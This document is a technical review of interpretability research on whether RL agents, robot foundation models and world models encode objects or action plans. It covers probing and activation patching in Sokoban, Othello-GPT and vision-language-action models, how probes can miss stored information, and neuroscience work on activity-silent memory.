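If an agent with slots beats one without them, slots helped with that task and that amount of training, but the task may not require them. A single equally good agent without slots is enough to prove that slots aren't required. EfficientZeroV2 is such an agent for lifting a block. *Patch Policy* (2026) describes policies that use patch features without slots to insert a cable, collect pens and hang up a tool with a real robot. These policies outperformed a fine-tuned OpenVLA on all three tasks.

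These agents may still represent objects explicitly, because a network without slots can learn to separate objects internally. DINO-WM's pretrained features are a likely place to find such representations. Slot attention can group features of this kind by object without labels, so they must already contain much of the information needed to tell objects apart.

Having slots also doesn't guarantee one object per slot. Even with SlotContrast, Nazirjonov and colleagues found the robot arm and its shadow in the same slot. That may be harmless for planning, because the shadow moves with the arm, but a researcher who assumed the slot held only the arm would be wrong.

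Most of these experiments also keep the important objects in view, so they test whether slots help an agent handle objects it can see. A model that plans well in PushT could still fail the three-cup task if the ball's slot started representing the screen as soon as the ball dropped behind it.

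## What trained agents encode in place of objects

Most policies have no separate slots for objects, and their training rewards successful actions rather than accurate records of objects. Researchers have found plans inside some of these networks, such as which way a box will move or where an arm will reach. The networks also contain information about objects, but the parts that choose actions seem to depend mostly on the plans.

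### How to tell a plan from an object record

Action-governed structure is internal organisation that follows what the agent will or could do, such as where to reach, rather than which objects exist. It is easy to mistake for an object record, a deictic representation or a motor command, because all of these usually vary together. If a robot always reaches for the ball, a probe for the ball's position could succeed whichever of these the robot has. To tell them apart, we have to change either the planned action or the objects while keeping the other the same.

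Suppose there are two mugs, with a ball under the left one and a grape under the right one. The robot has seen where both objects are and is about to lift the left mug to get the ball. The table shows how four changes would affect each kind of encoding.

| Change | Record of the ball | "The mug I am reaching for" | Planned place to reach | Motor command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for the grape instead | Same | Switches to the right mug | Changes | Changes |
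| The ball and grape trade places, and someone asks for the grape | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
| The arm starts from a different position | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| The left mug slides along with the ball, and the robot has yet to revise its plan | Changes | Follows the mug | Same | Same |

The place an agent plans to reach is an example of action-governed structure. It changes with the request even if no object has moved, and stays the same if a different object appears in the same place. A motor command behaves the same way, but it specifies particular movements, so it also depends on where the arm starts. A deictic representation uses the plan to pick out a mug, but then keeps referring to that mug.

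A deictic representation can also outlast any particular plan. *Lifeworld Analysis* gives the example of a flashlight that its owner represents as the-flashlight-I-keep-in-the-car. The flashlight keeps that role even when the owner has no plan to use it.

Philosophers have a similar idea. According to *Action Representations in Robotics* (2018), Mandik defined an action-oriented representation as one with at least partly imperative content, meaning it specifies something to do. Imperative content is hard to measure in activations, but we can measure whether activations change with the plan or with the objects.

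### A plan laid over a puzzle board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game without a world model. The agent is a recurrent network with three layers. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move.

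Bush and colleagues suspected that the agent planned in terms of squares. They defined two properties of a square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each property has the value up, down, left, right or never. These values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after watching the rest of the episode.

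They trained linear probes to predict each square's label from that square's 32 numbers in one layer. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which for each label is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is how often the probe is right when it gives a label, and recall is the share of that label's true cases that it finds. The table shows the average F1 over the five labels. The baseline probe sees only what is on the square.

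| Property of the square | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction the agent will step on from | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Direction a box will leave in | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

This baseline is easy to beat, because the contents of one square reveal little about where a box will go. When the probes could use the surrounding three-by-three block, the baselines rose to 0.46 and 0.52, but the best probes on the agent's activations reached 0.90 and 0.95. A linear probe with 32 inputs can't solve a Sokoban level, so the network must have computed much of the route itself.

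Neither property identifies a particular box. If two boxes will cross the same square, the label gives the direction of whichever crosses next. Bush and colleagues looked for future movements, so their results don't show whether the agent also tracks which box is which.

The plan doesn't seem to be a list of moves either. One test used probes trained to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's activations for the whole board. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes, but did only slightly better than probes given just the board. The plan is more like arrows drawn on a map, showing which way to go from whichever square the agent has reached. A list of moves could still be present in a form that linear probes can't detect.

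To test whether the agent uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. For comparison, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent solved by the long route.

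| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, untrained probes | Box's route | Box's route, untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The boxes, walls and targets were the same with and without the change, so the agent's behaviour followed the plan in its activations. The untrained vectors often worked too, perhaps because disturbing the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. But the trained vectors worked much more often, especially for the agent's own route.

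The arrows also develop before the agent moves. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, the arrows became better predictions of what it later did. The agent also formed routes for boxes on boards without a player, so it can encode what could happen to a box even when no one is there to push it.

### Reading the plan without a probe

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another agent of the same design and found that they could read much of its plan directly. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square, which form 32 maps of the board that the researchers call channels. In many channels, a high value on a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction.

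Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 carry planned paths. Eight carry the agent's next action, and another eight mark locations, mostly of targets but sometimes of boxes or the agent. The researchers could not interpret the other 21. They found similar mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately.

Taufeeque and colleagues then erased what some of the channels had carried over from the previous step. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the share by 41.3 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the 37 other channels. The agent therefore relies on the path channels to carry its plan forward. But the test doesn't show that the agent can do without information about objects, because the whole board is always in view. If the network loses a box's position, it can read it from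 the next image, but it has to work out a lost plan again.

The network uses objects throughout its planning. It starts routes at the boxes and targets it detects, extends them square by square, and stops them with help from the channels that mark where things are. But it can store what it learns about an object as information about movement. If a planned push to the right runs into a wall, a negative value appears at that square in the channel for pushing right, which encodes the wall only as a place where pushing right won't work. The negative value spreads back along the route and weakens it, so the network can switch to another route. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues made the value at the wall positive, and the plan continued straight through the wall.

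Changing the box-movement channels by hand made the agent take a different action in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for changes based on probes. For the channels that carry the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't control the agent.

### An apple, a banana and a place to reach

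In Sokoban, the board and the plan share the same grid. A robot must turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements, so there are more stages at which it could switch from encoding objects to encoding actions. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) looks for these stages in three vision-language-action models: MolmoBot, MolmoAct2 and π0.5. In each, a large backbone processes the images and instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, uses the backbone's activations to produce movements.

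The analysis uses three variables. V is the scene layout, which gives the location of each object. S is the object that the instruction asks for. G is the location of that object:

G = V(S)

Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. Then S is the apple, V(apple) is left, so G is left.

The researchers copied activations into this run from a donor run with a different scene, a different instruction or both. Each variable predicts a different pattern of reaches across three comparisons.

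| Comparison | Donor scene | Donor request | Reach after copying V | Reach after copying S | Reach after copying G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Banana left, apple right | Banana | Right | Right | Left |
| B | Apple left, banana right | Banana | Left | Right | Right |
| C | Banana left, apple right | Apple | Right | Left | Right |

In comparison A, the requested object differs between the two scenes, but its location is the same. If the copied activations carry V, the robot looks for the apple on the right, where it was in the donor's scene. If they carry S, it looks for the banana, which is also on the right in its own scene. If they carry only G, it still reaches left. As in the second change in the table of mugs, the objects change but the planned reach doesn't.

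Comparison B changes only the request, and the robot should reach right if the copied activations carry S or G. Comparison C changes only the layout, and the robot should reach right if the copied activations carry V or G. We therefore need all three comparisons to tell which variable the activations carry.

To measure the change in a reach, the researchers calculated

E = ⟨τ(patched) − τ(original), τ(reference) − τ(original)⟩ / ‖τ(reference) − τ(original)‖²

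Each τ is a path of the robot's hand, written as a list of positions. The reference path is the one the robot takes when someone asks for the other object in the original scene. The angle brackets denote the sum of the position-by-position products of the two differences, and the denominator is the squared length of the full difference. E is 0 if the patch moves the path no closer to the reference and 1 if it moves the path all the way there. If every point moves three quarters of the way, E is 0.75.

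The researchers used 13 pairs of household objects. They first patched what the action expert receives from the backbone, one layer or three adjacent layers at a time. In comparisons B and C, where the target's location changes, a narrow band of layers had most of the effect. Patching the best three layers gave an average E of about 0.7 in MolmoBot, and more than 0.7 in π0.5 and 0.4 in MolmoAct2. In comparison A, E never went above 0.022 in either direction, at any layer in any model. The action expert's path therefore depended on where the target was, but hardly at all on whether it was an apple or a banana.

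The result in comparison A could also occur if the action expert receives both the layout and the requested object, and computes the object's location itself. Copying both from the donor run would give it a request for the banana and a layout with the banana on the left, so it would still reach left.

To test this alternative, the researchers patched smaller groups of the backbone's activations at the same layers: those for the images, for the noun that names the object, or for all the text. In comparison A, E stayed within 0.05 of zero for each group, while effects in B and C ranged from 0.42 to 0.88. If the layout had been in the image activations and the requested object in the noun activations, copying only one of those groups should have redirected the reach. But if both were in the same text activations, copying all the text would have moved them together and left the reach unchanged,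 so the check makes the alternative less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Objects in the early layers

The same models use information about objects before it reaches the action expert. Copying early-layer image activations from a donor with a different layout sent the arm towards the other object, and E was close to 1 for the more influential camera. This happened in both A and C, as we would expect if these activations carry V.

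When early activations for the noun "banana" were copied from a scene with the banana on the left into one with it on the right, the arm moved right. The copied activations must therefore have specified which object to get rather than where to reach. In *STAGE*, OpenVLA's movements rarely changed with the requested object, but the models in this experiment clearly use the noun to choose between objects.

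In later layers, the target's location appears in the activations for words unrelated to location. At layer 18 of MolmoAct2, patching the activations for four pieces of text had 89 percent of the effect of patching those for all the text in comparison C. The four were the noun, the full stop after the instruction, the "The" that follows it, and a "the" in a later phrase about the robot's state. In π0.5, the image activations also carry the target's location, because they can take in information from the instruction. A researcher who probed only the image activations could therefore miss the planned reach in MolmoAct2 but find it in π0.5.

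The action expert may still receive more than a location. E measures movement towards the other object, so it could miss information about how to grip the target. The researchers also trained a version of MolmoBot whose action expert receives only three of the backbone's 36 layers. It succeeded in 46.7 percent of 3,000 simulated episodes, about the same as the original's 46.9 percent. Those three layers must be enough for picking up and placing objects, which presumably takes more than knowing whether the target is on the left or right.

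All of the patching took place at the first time step, with both objects in view and only two possible locations, so the tests can't show whether V, S or G would persist after someone covered the apple.

### A location or a movement?

G could be a coordinate that the action expert turns into a movement, or it could already be a plan for that movement. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* leaves both possibilities open. In its experiments, the robot started in the same state in both runs. Starting the arm from a different position in the donor run might distinguish the two possibilities, since the movement would change but the target's coordinate wouldn't.

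*Not All Features Are Created Equal* describes activations that are closer to a motor command. The researchers recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then played them back at every time step while the robot faced another scene. The robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes. In a test on a physical arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after recording. In all 50 trials, the arm closed its gripper at the object's old position, picking up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closing on empty air.

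The played-back activations evidently didn't refer to the object in a way that let the robot find it again. But in the simulated cross-task tests, the researchers overwrote the last two layers of the action expert, where the network has nearly finished producing the movement. Copying activations from there may be almost the same as copying the movement, and it provides little evidence about what earlier layers encode. The effect was also much weaker in two other models, at 52.1 percent for SmolVLA and 57.0 percent for GR00T N1.5.

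### World models that encode a ball

A world model has to predict where a ball will appear next whether or not anyone plans to hit it, so encoding the ball itself is more useful to a world model than to a policy. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, that had learned to predict frames of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next ones, while DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image.

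The table shows the R² of the best linear probes for Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks.

| Property | IRIS | DIAMOND | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.81 | −1.31 |
| Ball's vertical position | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Paddle's position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The paddle scores are weak evidence about the models, because a linear probe can read the paddle's position straight from the pixels. The ball scores are more informative, since probes for the ball on raw pixels and on an untrained network did worse than always guessing its average position. In Pong, which has fewer objects on the screen, the ball scores rose to 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. In Breakout, the score for the ball's horizontal position is already 0.83 in the part of IRIS that compresses each frame, and the part that predicts what comes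 next raises it by only 0.02.

Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses this information, by shifting its activations along the direction that the probe had found for each property. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97 for each ball coordinate and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

The test is weaker than the one in Sokoban, though. A large enough shift in almost any direction will change a network's predictions, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also shows only that the predictions changed, not that the predicted ball moved to where the shift should have put it. The largest shifts had about 16 times as much effect for the paddle as for the ball, which Zhang takes as a sign that the model relies more on the paddle. But the two properties may normally vary by very different amounts,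 so a shift of the same size may be a much bigger change for one than for the other.

IRIS and DIAMOND therefore give good evidence that networks can encode an object's position without slots, but weaker evidence that they use that information. The early layers of the robot policies are a better example of networks using object information, because copying the layout redirected the arm to a predictable place.

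### Food that is out of view

The Sokoban agents always see the whole board, and the experiments with robots and Atari games didn't test memory for hidden objects. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to remember things they can't see. Each agent searches for food and water on a 96-by-96 grid while avoiding predators, but it sees only the 99 squares around it. The agents are recurrent networks with no world model.

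After exploring, the agents returned to places where they had found food, preferring those where they had seen more cows, which they eat, and met fewer predators. They must therefore have kept some information that depended on what they had found there, though it could have been about places or routes rather than particular cows.

Linear probes could recover an agent's position relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. But the researchers had also trained these agents to predict their own position. In agents without this extra training, the probes did no better than chance. Those agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, so they could manage in a small arena without the position code that the probes had found in the other agents.

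The researchers couldn't record the locations of all the trees, rocks and lakes, which limited what they could learn about how the agents used landmarks. Their probes show that an agent can encode where it has been and where it is going, but they don't show whether it also encodes where the food is.

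## How a probe can miss what the agent keeps

Some of the foraging agents that Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained did well in small arenas, although linear probes could not recover the agents' positions. Such an agent may keep a record of its position that the probe can't read, in which case the result is a false negative. Or it may keep no such record and find its way by other means. The negative result is then correct, but it doesn't show that nothing inside the agent guides its behaviour.

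Suppose a robot is about to reach left for an apple, and the last few layers of its network encode only where to reach. A probe trained on those layers to tell apples from bananas would do no better than guessing. That result would correctly show that the layers don't encode the type of fruit, but they still direct the arm.

If the probe has missed a record of the object, the researcher needs a better probe, more data or a different place to look, but if the agent keeps no such record, the researcher needs to probe for something else, such as the planned reach.

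### Black and white, or mine and yours

A probe can miss a record the agent keeps because the researcher chose the wrong variable. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network received only the names of squares, such as E3, and learned to predict legal next moves. After it had trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time.

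Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Their linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4 percent in every layer, not much better than the 26.7 percent on an untrained network. Probes with two layers, which can combine activations nonlinearly, had an error rate as low as 1.7 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form.

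In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels. Their linear probes had to distinguish the discs of the player whose turn it was ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"), rather than black discs from white.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error in any layer (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | 20.4 |
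| Linear, Nanda and colleagues | Black, white, empty | 25.0 |
| Two-layer, Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | 1.7 |
| Linear, Nanda and colleagues | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4 |

The first linear probes learned almost nothing about colour, even though their error was only 20 to 25 percent. About 47 percent of squares hold a disc, so a probe that identified every occupied square but chose colours at random would be wrong on half of those, or 23.5 percent of all squares.

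The reason they failed is simple. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. A disc is "mine" when m = ct is +1. If the network stores m, then the colour is

c = mt

A positive m means black on half of the turns and white on the other half, so m alone gives no information about colour. Storing t as well doesn't help a linear probe. To find black discs, the probe would have to score high when m and t have the same sign and low when they differ, but any weighted sum of m and t has the same average over the two matching pairs as over the two mixed pairs.

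*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that "mine" and "yours" are the more natural variables here because the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. Its linear probes for these labels were 90.8 percent accurate in the first layer and 99.5 percent accurate in the last.

The network also uses this record to predict moves. When Nanda and colleagues added a probe's direction to the activations to change a disc's owner in the record, the network's predictions mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against that board, the predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the change.

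Late in the game, though, the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the network's own predictions were right. From about move 30, the predictions were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the probes, and this became more common as the board filled up. A simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty. Probing those earlier layers for a complete board would correctly find none, even though the layers already determine the moves. But the network still uses its board representation in late positions, because editing it there changed the predictions.

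### A ball that is always "three metres ahead"

Embodied agents raise the same problem when they store positions relative to their own bodies. Let d be the ball's offset from the agent in the frame of the world, as metres east and metres north. Let e be the egocentric offset, as metres ahead of the agent and metres to its left. If θ is the agent's heading, measured anticlockwise from east, then e = R(θ)ᵀd, where R(θ) is the matrix for a rotation through θ. Written out,

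e₁ = d₁ cos θ + d₂ sin θ

e₂ = −d₁ sin θ + d₂ cos θ

Suppose the agent stores e and nothing else about the ball. Suppose also that the heading θ is uniform and independent of d, and that d is isotropic, meaning the ball is equally likely to lie in any compass direction. A linear probe for e only has to copy the stored value, so its R² is 1.

For d, the best weights for a linear probe are Cov(d, e) Cov(e)⁻¹, where Cov is the covariance. Both offsets average zero, so

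Cov(d, e) = E[deᵀ] = E[ddᵀR(θ)] = E[ddᵀ] E[R(θ)] = σ² E[R(θ)] = 0

Here σ² is the variance of each coordinate of d. The second step substitutes dᵀR(θ) for eᵀ. The third holds because heading and offset are independent, and the fourth because d is isotropic. The last holds because every entry of R(θ) is plus or minus a sine or cosine, which averages to zero over a full circle. The probe's weights are therefore all zero, so it always predicts the average offset and its R² is 0.

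For example, suppose e encodes that the ball is three metres ahead of the agent. The ball is then three metres east of the agent if the agent faces east, and three metres west if it faces west, so the same activations go with opposite compass directions.

Giving the linear probe sin θ and cos θ as extra inputs changes nothing, because they are uncorrelated with d too. What the probe needs are their products with e:

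d₁ = e₁ cos θ − e₂ sin θ

d₂ = e₁ sin θ + e₂ cos θ

Each coordinate of d is a sum or difference of two products, so a linear probe given the four products recovers d with an R² of 1.

The original zero is a false negative if the agent's activations also contain its heading, because they then contain d and the linear probe missed it. If they don't contain the heading, every compass direction remains equally likely, so even the most flexible probe could recover only the distance to the ball. The result for d is then correct. But it would be wrong to report that the agent doesn't know where the ball is, because e is what the agent needs to turn and walk to it.

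The score also depends on which headings appear in the data. If the headings are spread evenly within α radians on either side of one direction, the R² for d becomes (sin α / α)².

| Headings in the data | R² of the best linear probe for d |
|---|---|
| Full circle | 0 |
| Within 90° either side | 0.41 |
| Within 45° either side | 0.81 |
| Within 30° either side | 0.91 |

Two researchers could study the same agent and disagree completely if one of them recorded only episodes in which the agent faced the screens.

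### Information in a form the probe can't read

A probe for the right variable may still fail because of how the network encodes that variable. Suppose an agent stores its heading as a point on a circle, with coordinates sin θ and cos θ. A linear probe for the angle, from −180 to 180 degrees, can reach an R² of only 6/π², or about 0.61, because headings of 179 and −179 degrees are almost the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the scale. A probe for sin θ and cos θ would reach an R² of 1. Other variables can pose the same problem. Lee and colleagues list studies that found circles for days of the week in language models, and spirals for numbers.

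Some properties belong to pairs of things. Vision transformers divide an image into patches, and Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether their activations reveal that two patches belong to the same object. They compared two main kinds of probe, where x and y are the activations for the two patches and σ turns a score into a probability:

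linear: σ(Wx + Wy + b)

quadratic: σ(xᵀWy + b)

The linear version of the probe can't represent whether two patches belong to the same object, however well the network separates objects, because it scores each patch separately and adds the scores. Suppose two mug patches have a total high enough to count as the same object, and so do two plate patches. A mug patch and a plate patch then have a total halfway between those two, which is also high enough, so the probe wrongly classifies them as the same object. The quadratic version multiplies the activations of one patch by those of the other, so it can give a high score when they match and a low one when they don't.

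On DINOv2-Large, a network from the family that supplies features to the world model DINO-WM, the quadratic probe was right for 90.2 percent of pairs. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6 percent. The linear probe did significantly worse. The researchers also took the part of the activations that the quadratic probe reads and shuffled it among the patches. This made individual objects harder to separate, and the score for separating them fell from 35.1 to 28.2, even after the researchers retrained the output layer. They accept that this doesn't establish a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

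Even a more flexible probe can miss what a network stores. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols and then repeat them. The smallest networks stored each symbol in the same activations but at a different magnitude.

A single number can show how this works. Suppose an agent must remember three turns, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each +1 for left or −1 for right, and stores

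h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃

The agent reads each turn from the sign of h, positive for left and negative for right, but it can read a later turn only after removing the terms for the earlier ones. For left, right, left, h is 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76. This is positive, so the agent turns left and subtracts 1. That leaves −0.24, so the second turn is right. Adding back 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is left.

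A linear probe must predict the second turn directly from h. The second turn is left when h is 1.56, 1.24, −0.44 or −0.76, and right when it is 0.76, 0.44, −1.24 or −1.56. No single cut-off separates the two groups.

The table shows how accurately three probes recovered the symbols from the networks' hidden states, in percent. The onion probe removes one layer at a time, as in the example.

| Probe | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 1,024 units |
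|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 31 | 89 | 99 |
| Two or more layers | 4 | 55 | 98 | 100 |
| Onion | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The 64-unit networks repeated 97 percent of sequences perfectly, so the two standard probes missed a nearly complete memory. The probes' near-zero scores seem to count whole sequences, since guessing would get about 3 percent of single symbols right. A probe could have decoded some symbols in each sequence and still scored close to zero.

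Csordás and colleagues also changed individual symbols in the 64-unit networks' memory by adding the difference between two symbols, scaled to the right magnitude. This produced the intended sequence 87 percent of the time, so the networks do use the onion code. They point out that such a code suits a list that comes out in a fixed order and can't serve as general storage. An agent that might need any of three hidden objects next would need a different code. The larger networks had enough room to give each position in the sequence its own set of directions, and did so.

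### The case for linear probes

The most powerful probe available isn't always the best choice, because a flexible probe may learn the task itself. Suppose an agent's activations contain a list of its recent turns and steps. A large enough probe could learn to add them up and output the agent's position, even if the agent never computes it. Lee and colleagues note that some researchers looking for sentence structure in language models chose linear probes so that the probes couldn't learn to parse sentences themselves.

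The egocentric example has the same problem. A probe that multiplies e by sin θ and cos θ recovers the ball's position in the world, but the probe performs the rotation. Its success shows that the information is present but does not show that the agent ever performs the rotation.

A second argument for linear probes comes from how networks read their own activations. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) points out that transformers pass much of their information through linear steps, including the final step, which scores possible next words. The paper proves that anything such a step reads must lie in a set of directions that stays the same across contexts. If a later step can use only weighted sums of activations, a linear probe is a fair test of what that step could use.

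Their own experiment removed that constraint. They trained a small transformer to divide in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and replaced its linear output step with a more flexible one. The network got about 95 percent of answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20 percent. In some runs, the network still arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. A robot policy that computes its movements with several nonlinear layers could similarly keep information in a form that linear probes can't read.

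Csordás and colleagues found something similar in recurrent networks. When a 64-unit network had to repeat the symbols without receiving its own earlier outputs, it couldn't remove the layers of an onion code one by one. It learned a different code, from which a linear probe recovered 89 percent of sequences. So it helps to know how a network will read its memory before choosing a probe.

Comparisons with other networks can show whether a probe's high score comes from the network or from the probe's own flexibility. On an untrained Othello-GPT, the two-layer probes were wrong at least 25.4 percent of the time, so they hadn't learned to reconstruct the board from traces of the moves. The quadratic probe for objects scored only 76.3 percent on MAE, a vision transformer trained to fill in missing patches, which suggests its 90.2 percent on DINOv2-Large reflects something particular to that network.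 Researchers can also use control tasks, which measure how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels.

### Looking in the wrong place or at the wrong time

Even a good probe fails if it reads activations that don't contain the information. In a transformer, the information may remain at an earlier position in the sequence until the network uses it. In Othello-GPT, for example, each input item represents one move, so before the first attention step, the activations for the latest move contain nothing about the earlier ones. A probe for which squares were empty was right 76.8 percent of the time at that point, and 98.9 percent of the time immediately after the first attention step, which brings in the earlier moves.

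That network retrieves the information at every move, but a transformer in the three-cup task need not retrieve it until it has to choose a ramp. If the ball drops at step 5 and the agent chooses at step 15, a probe on step 10 might find nothing. A probe on step 15 might find the ball's position, but by then the agent could have turned it into a plan.

What a probe finds can depend on the layer it reads as well as on time. Li, Salehi and colleagues gave DINOv2 a picture containing two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers, the quadratic probe could tell the identical cars apart. In later layers, it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object. Someone who probed only the last layer would conclude that the network can't distinguish two identical objects, even though its middle layers did. This result comes from a single test picture,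 but other images of identical cars showed the same separation.

The agent may also keep information about the ball outside its network, in its heading or a robot arm's joint angles. We should therefore try these as inputs to the probe before concluding that the agent has no memory of the ball.

### Memories without activity

Neuroscientists face a harder version of this problem because they can't record everything that might store a memory. They usually assumed that the brain holds something in mind by keeping neurons firing. Another view, called activity-silent working memory, is that a brief change in the strength of the connections between neurons can store it while the neurons are quiet.

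The review *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex* describes monkeys that had to remember a location and later look towards it. At first, activity in the prefrontal cortex reflected the location. When the monkeys did a second task during the delay, that signal nearly disappeared, then returned when the task ended. A probe trained on activity during the second task would have found little trace of the location, although the information must have been kept somewhere.

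Wolff, Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography*, proposed detecting these states with a method they compare to echolocation. While people remembered the angle of a striped pattern, the researchers showed them a bright, irrelevant image and recorded the brain's response through electrodes on the scalp.

To see why this "ping" could work, suppose a neuron's response is its input multiplied by the strength of a connection, which is 0.8 if the person is remembering "left" and 0.2 if they are remembering "right". With no input, the response is zero in both cases, so no probe on the response can decode the memory. An input of 1 produces responses of 0.8 and 0.2, from which a probe can decode it.

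A later experiment seemed to confirm this. Researchers could decode a memory that people had set aside for later only after a visual impulse, or ping. The ping did not make memories that people no longer needed decodable. But Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent*, reanalysed the data and found that the set-aside memories had been electrically active all along. They could decode them throughout the delay from alpha power, the strength of brain waves at about ten cycles per second. They could also decode them from the original voltage signal when they used only the sessions with clearer recordings. The earlier researchers had used a signal too weak for the amount of data they had.

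Barbosa and colleagues also found that the ping made responses vary less from trial to trial. This lower variability would make an active memory easier to decode without reactivating a silent one. In *Correction*, Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2022) withdrew a comparison of how different sessions responded to the ping, but the main decoding results still hold. The reanalysis doesn't rule out silent memory in general, and magnetic pulses to the brain had a different effect that may fit silent memory better. Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (2025) report in *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout* that researchers still disagree about why pings work.

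Artificial networks show that silent storage is at least possible. Recurrent networks whose connections change briefly with use can hold information over short delays with little continuing activity. They show more continuing activity when a task requires them to transform the information. Masse, Rosen and Freedman (2020), in *Reevaluating the Role of Persistent Neural Activity in Short-Term Memory*, argue that how the brain stores a memory also depends on what the task demands. Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, trained networks with and without changing connections to remember objects. Both kinds kept their memories despite distractions during the delay, so changing connections aren't essential for this kind of memory.

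Silent memory is a problem in an artificial agent only if the researcher leaves part of what the agent carries forward out of the probe's input. That information is in the agent's body, its surroundings or the computer's memory, so the researcher can record all of it and give the probe the changing connections too. The same precaution applies to more common designs such as the LSTM, which carries two sets of numbers from step to step. A probe on one set may miss information held in the other.

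### Too little data or variation

Barbosa and colleagues' reanalysis shows how easily a weak signal can look like no signal in a small dataset. Suppose a probe for the three cups would be right 45 percent of the time in the long run, compared with 33 percent for guessing. With 30 held-out episodes, a researcher might set a threshold of 15 correct answers, which guessing would reach about 4 percent of the time. The probe would reach it in only 36 percent of such experiments. With 300 episodes and a threshold of 114, which guessing would reach about 5 percent of the time, the probe would reach it in about 99 percent.

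Too little training data causes a different problem because it makes the probe itself worse. In Huang and Chang's experiment on counting shapes, the probes had fewer training images than input activations. Nanda and colleagues found that their Othello probes needed around 100,000 training examples before they stopped improving, and that many examples are easy to collect from a board game but harder to collect from a physical robot. Training the probe on sets of different sizes can help show whether it has enough data. If its score is still rising at the largest size, we can infer little about the network from a low score.

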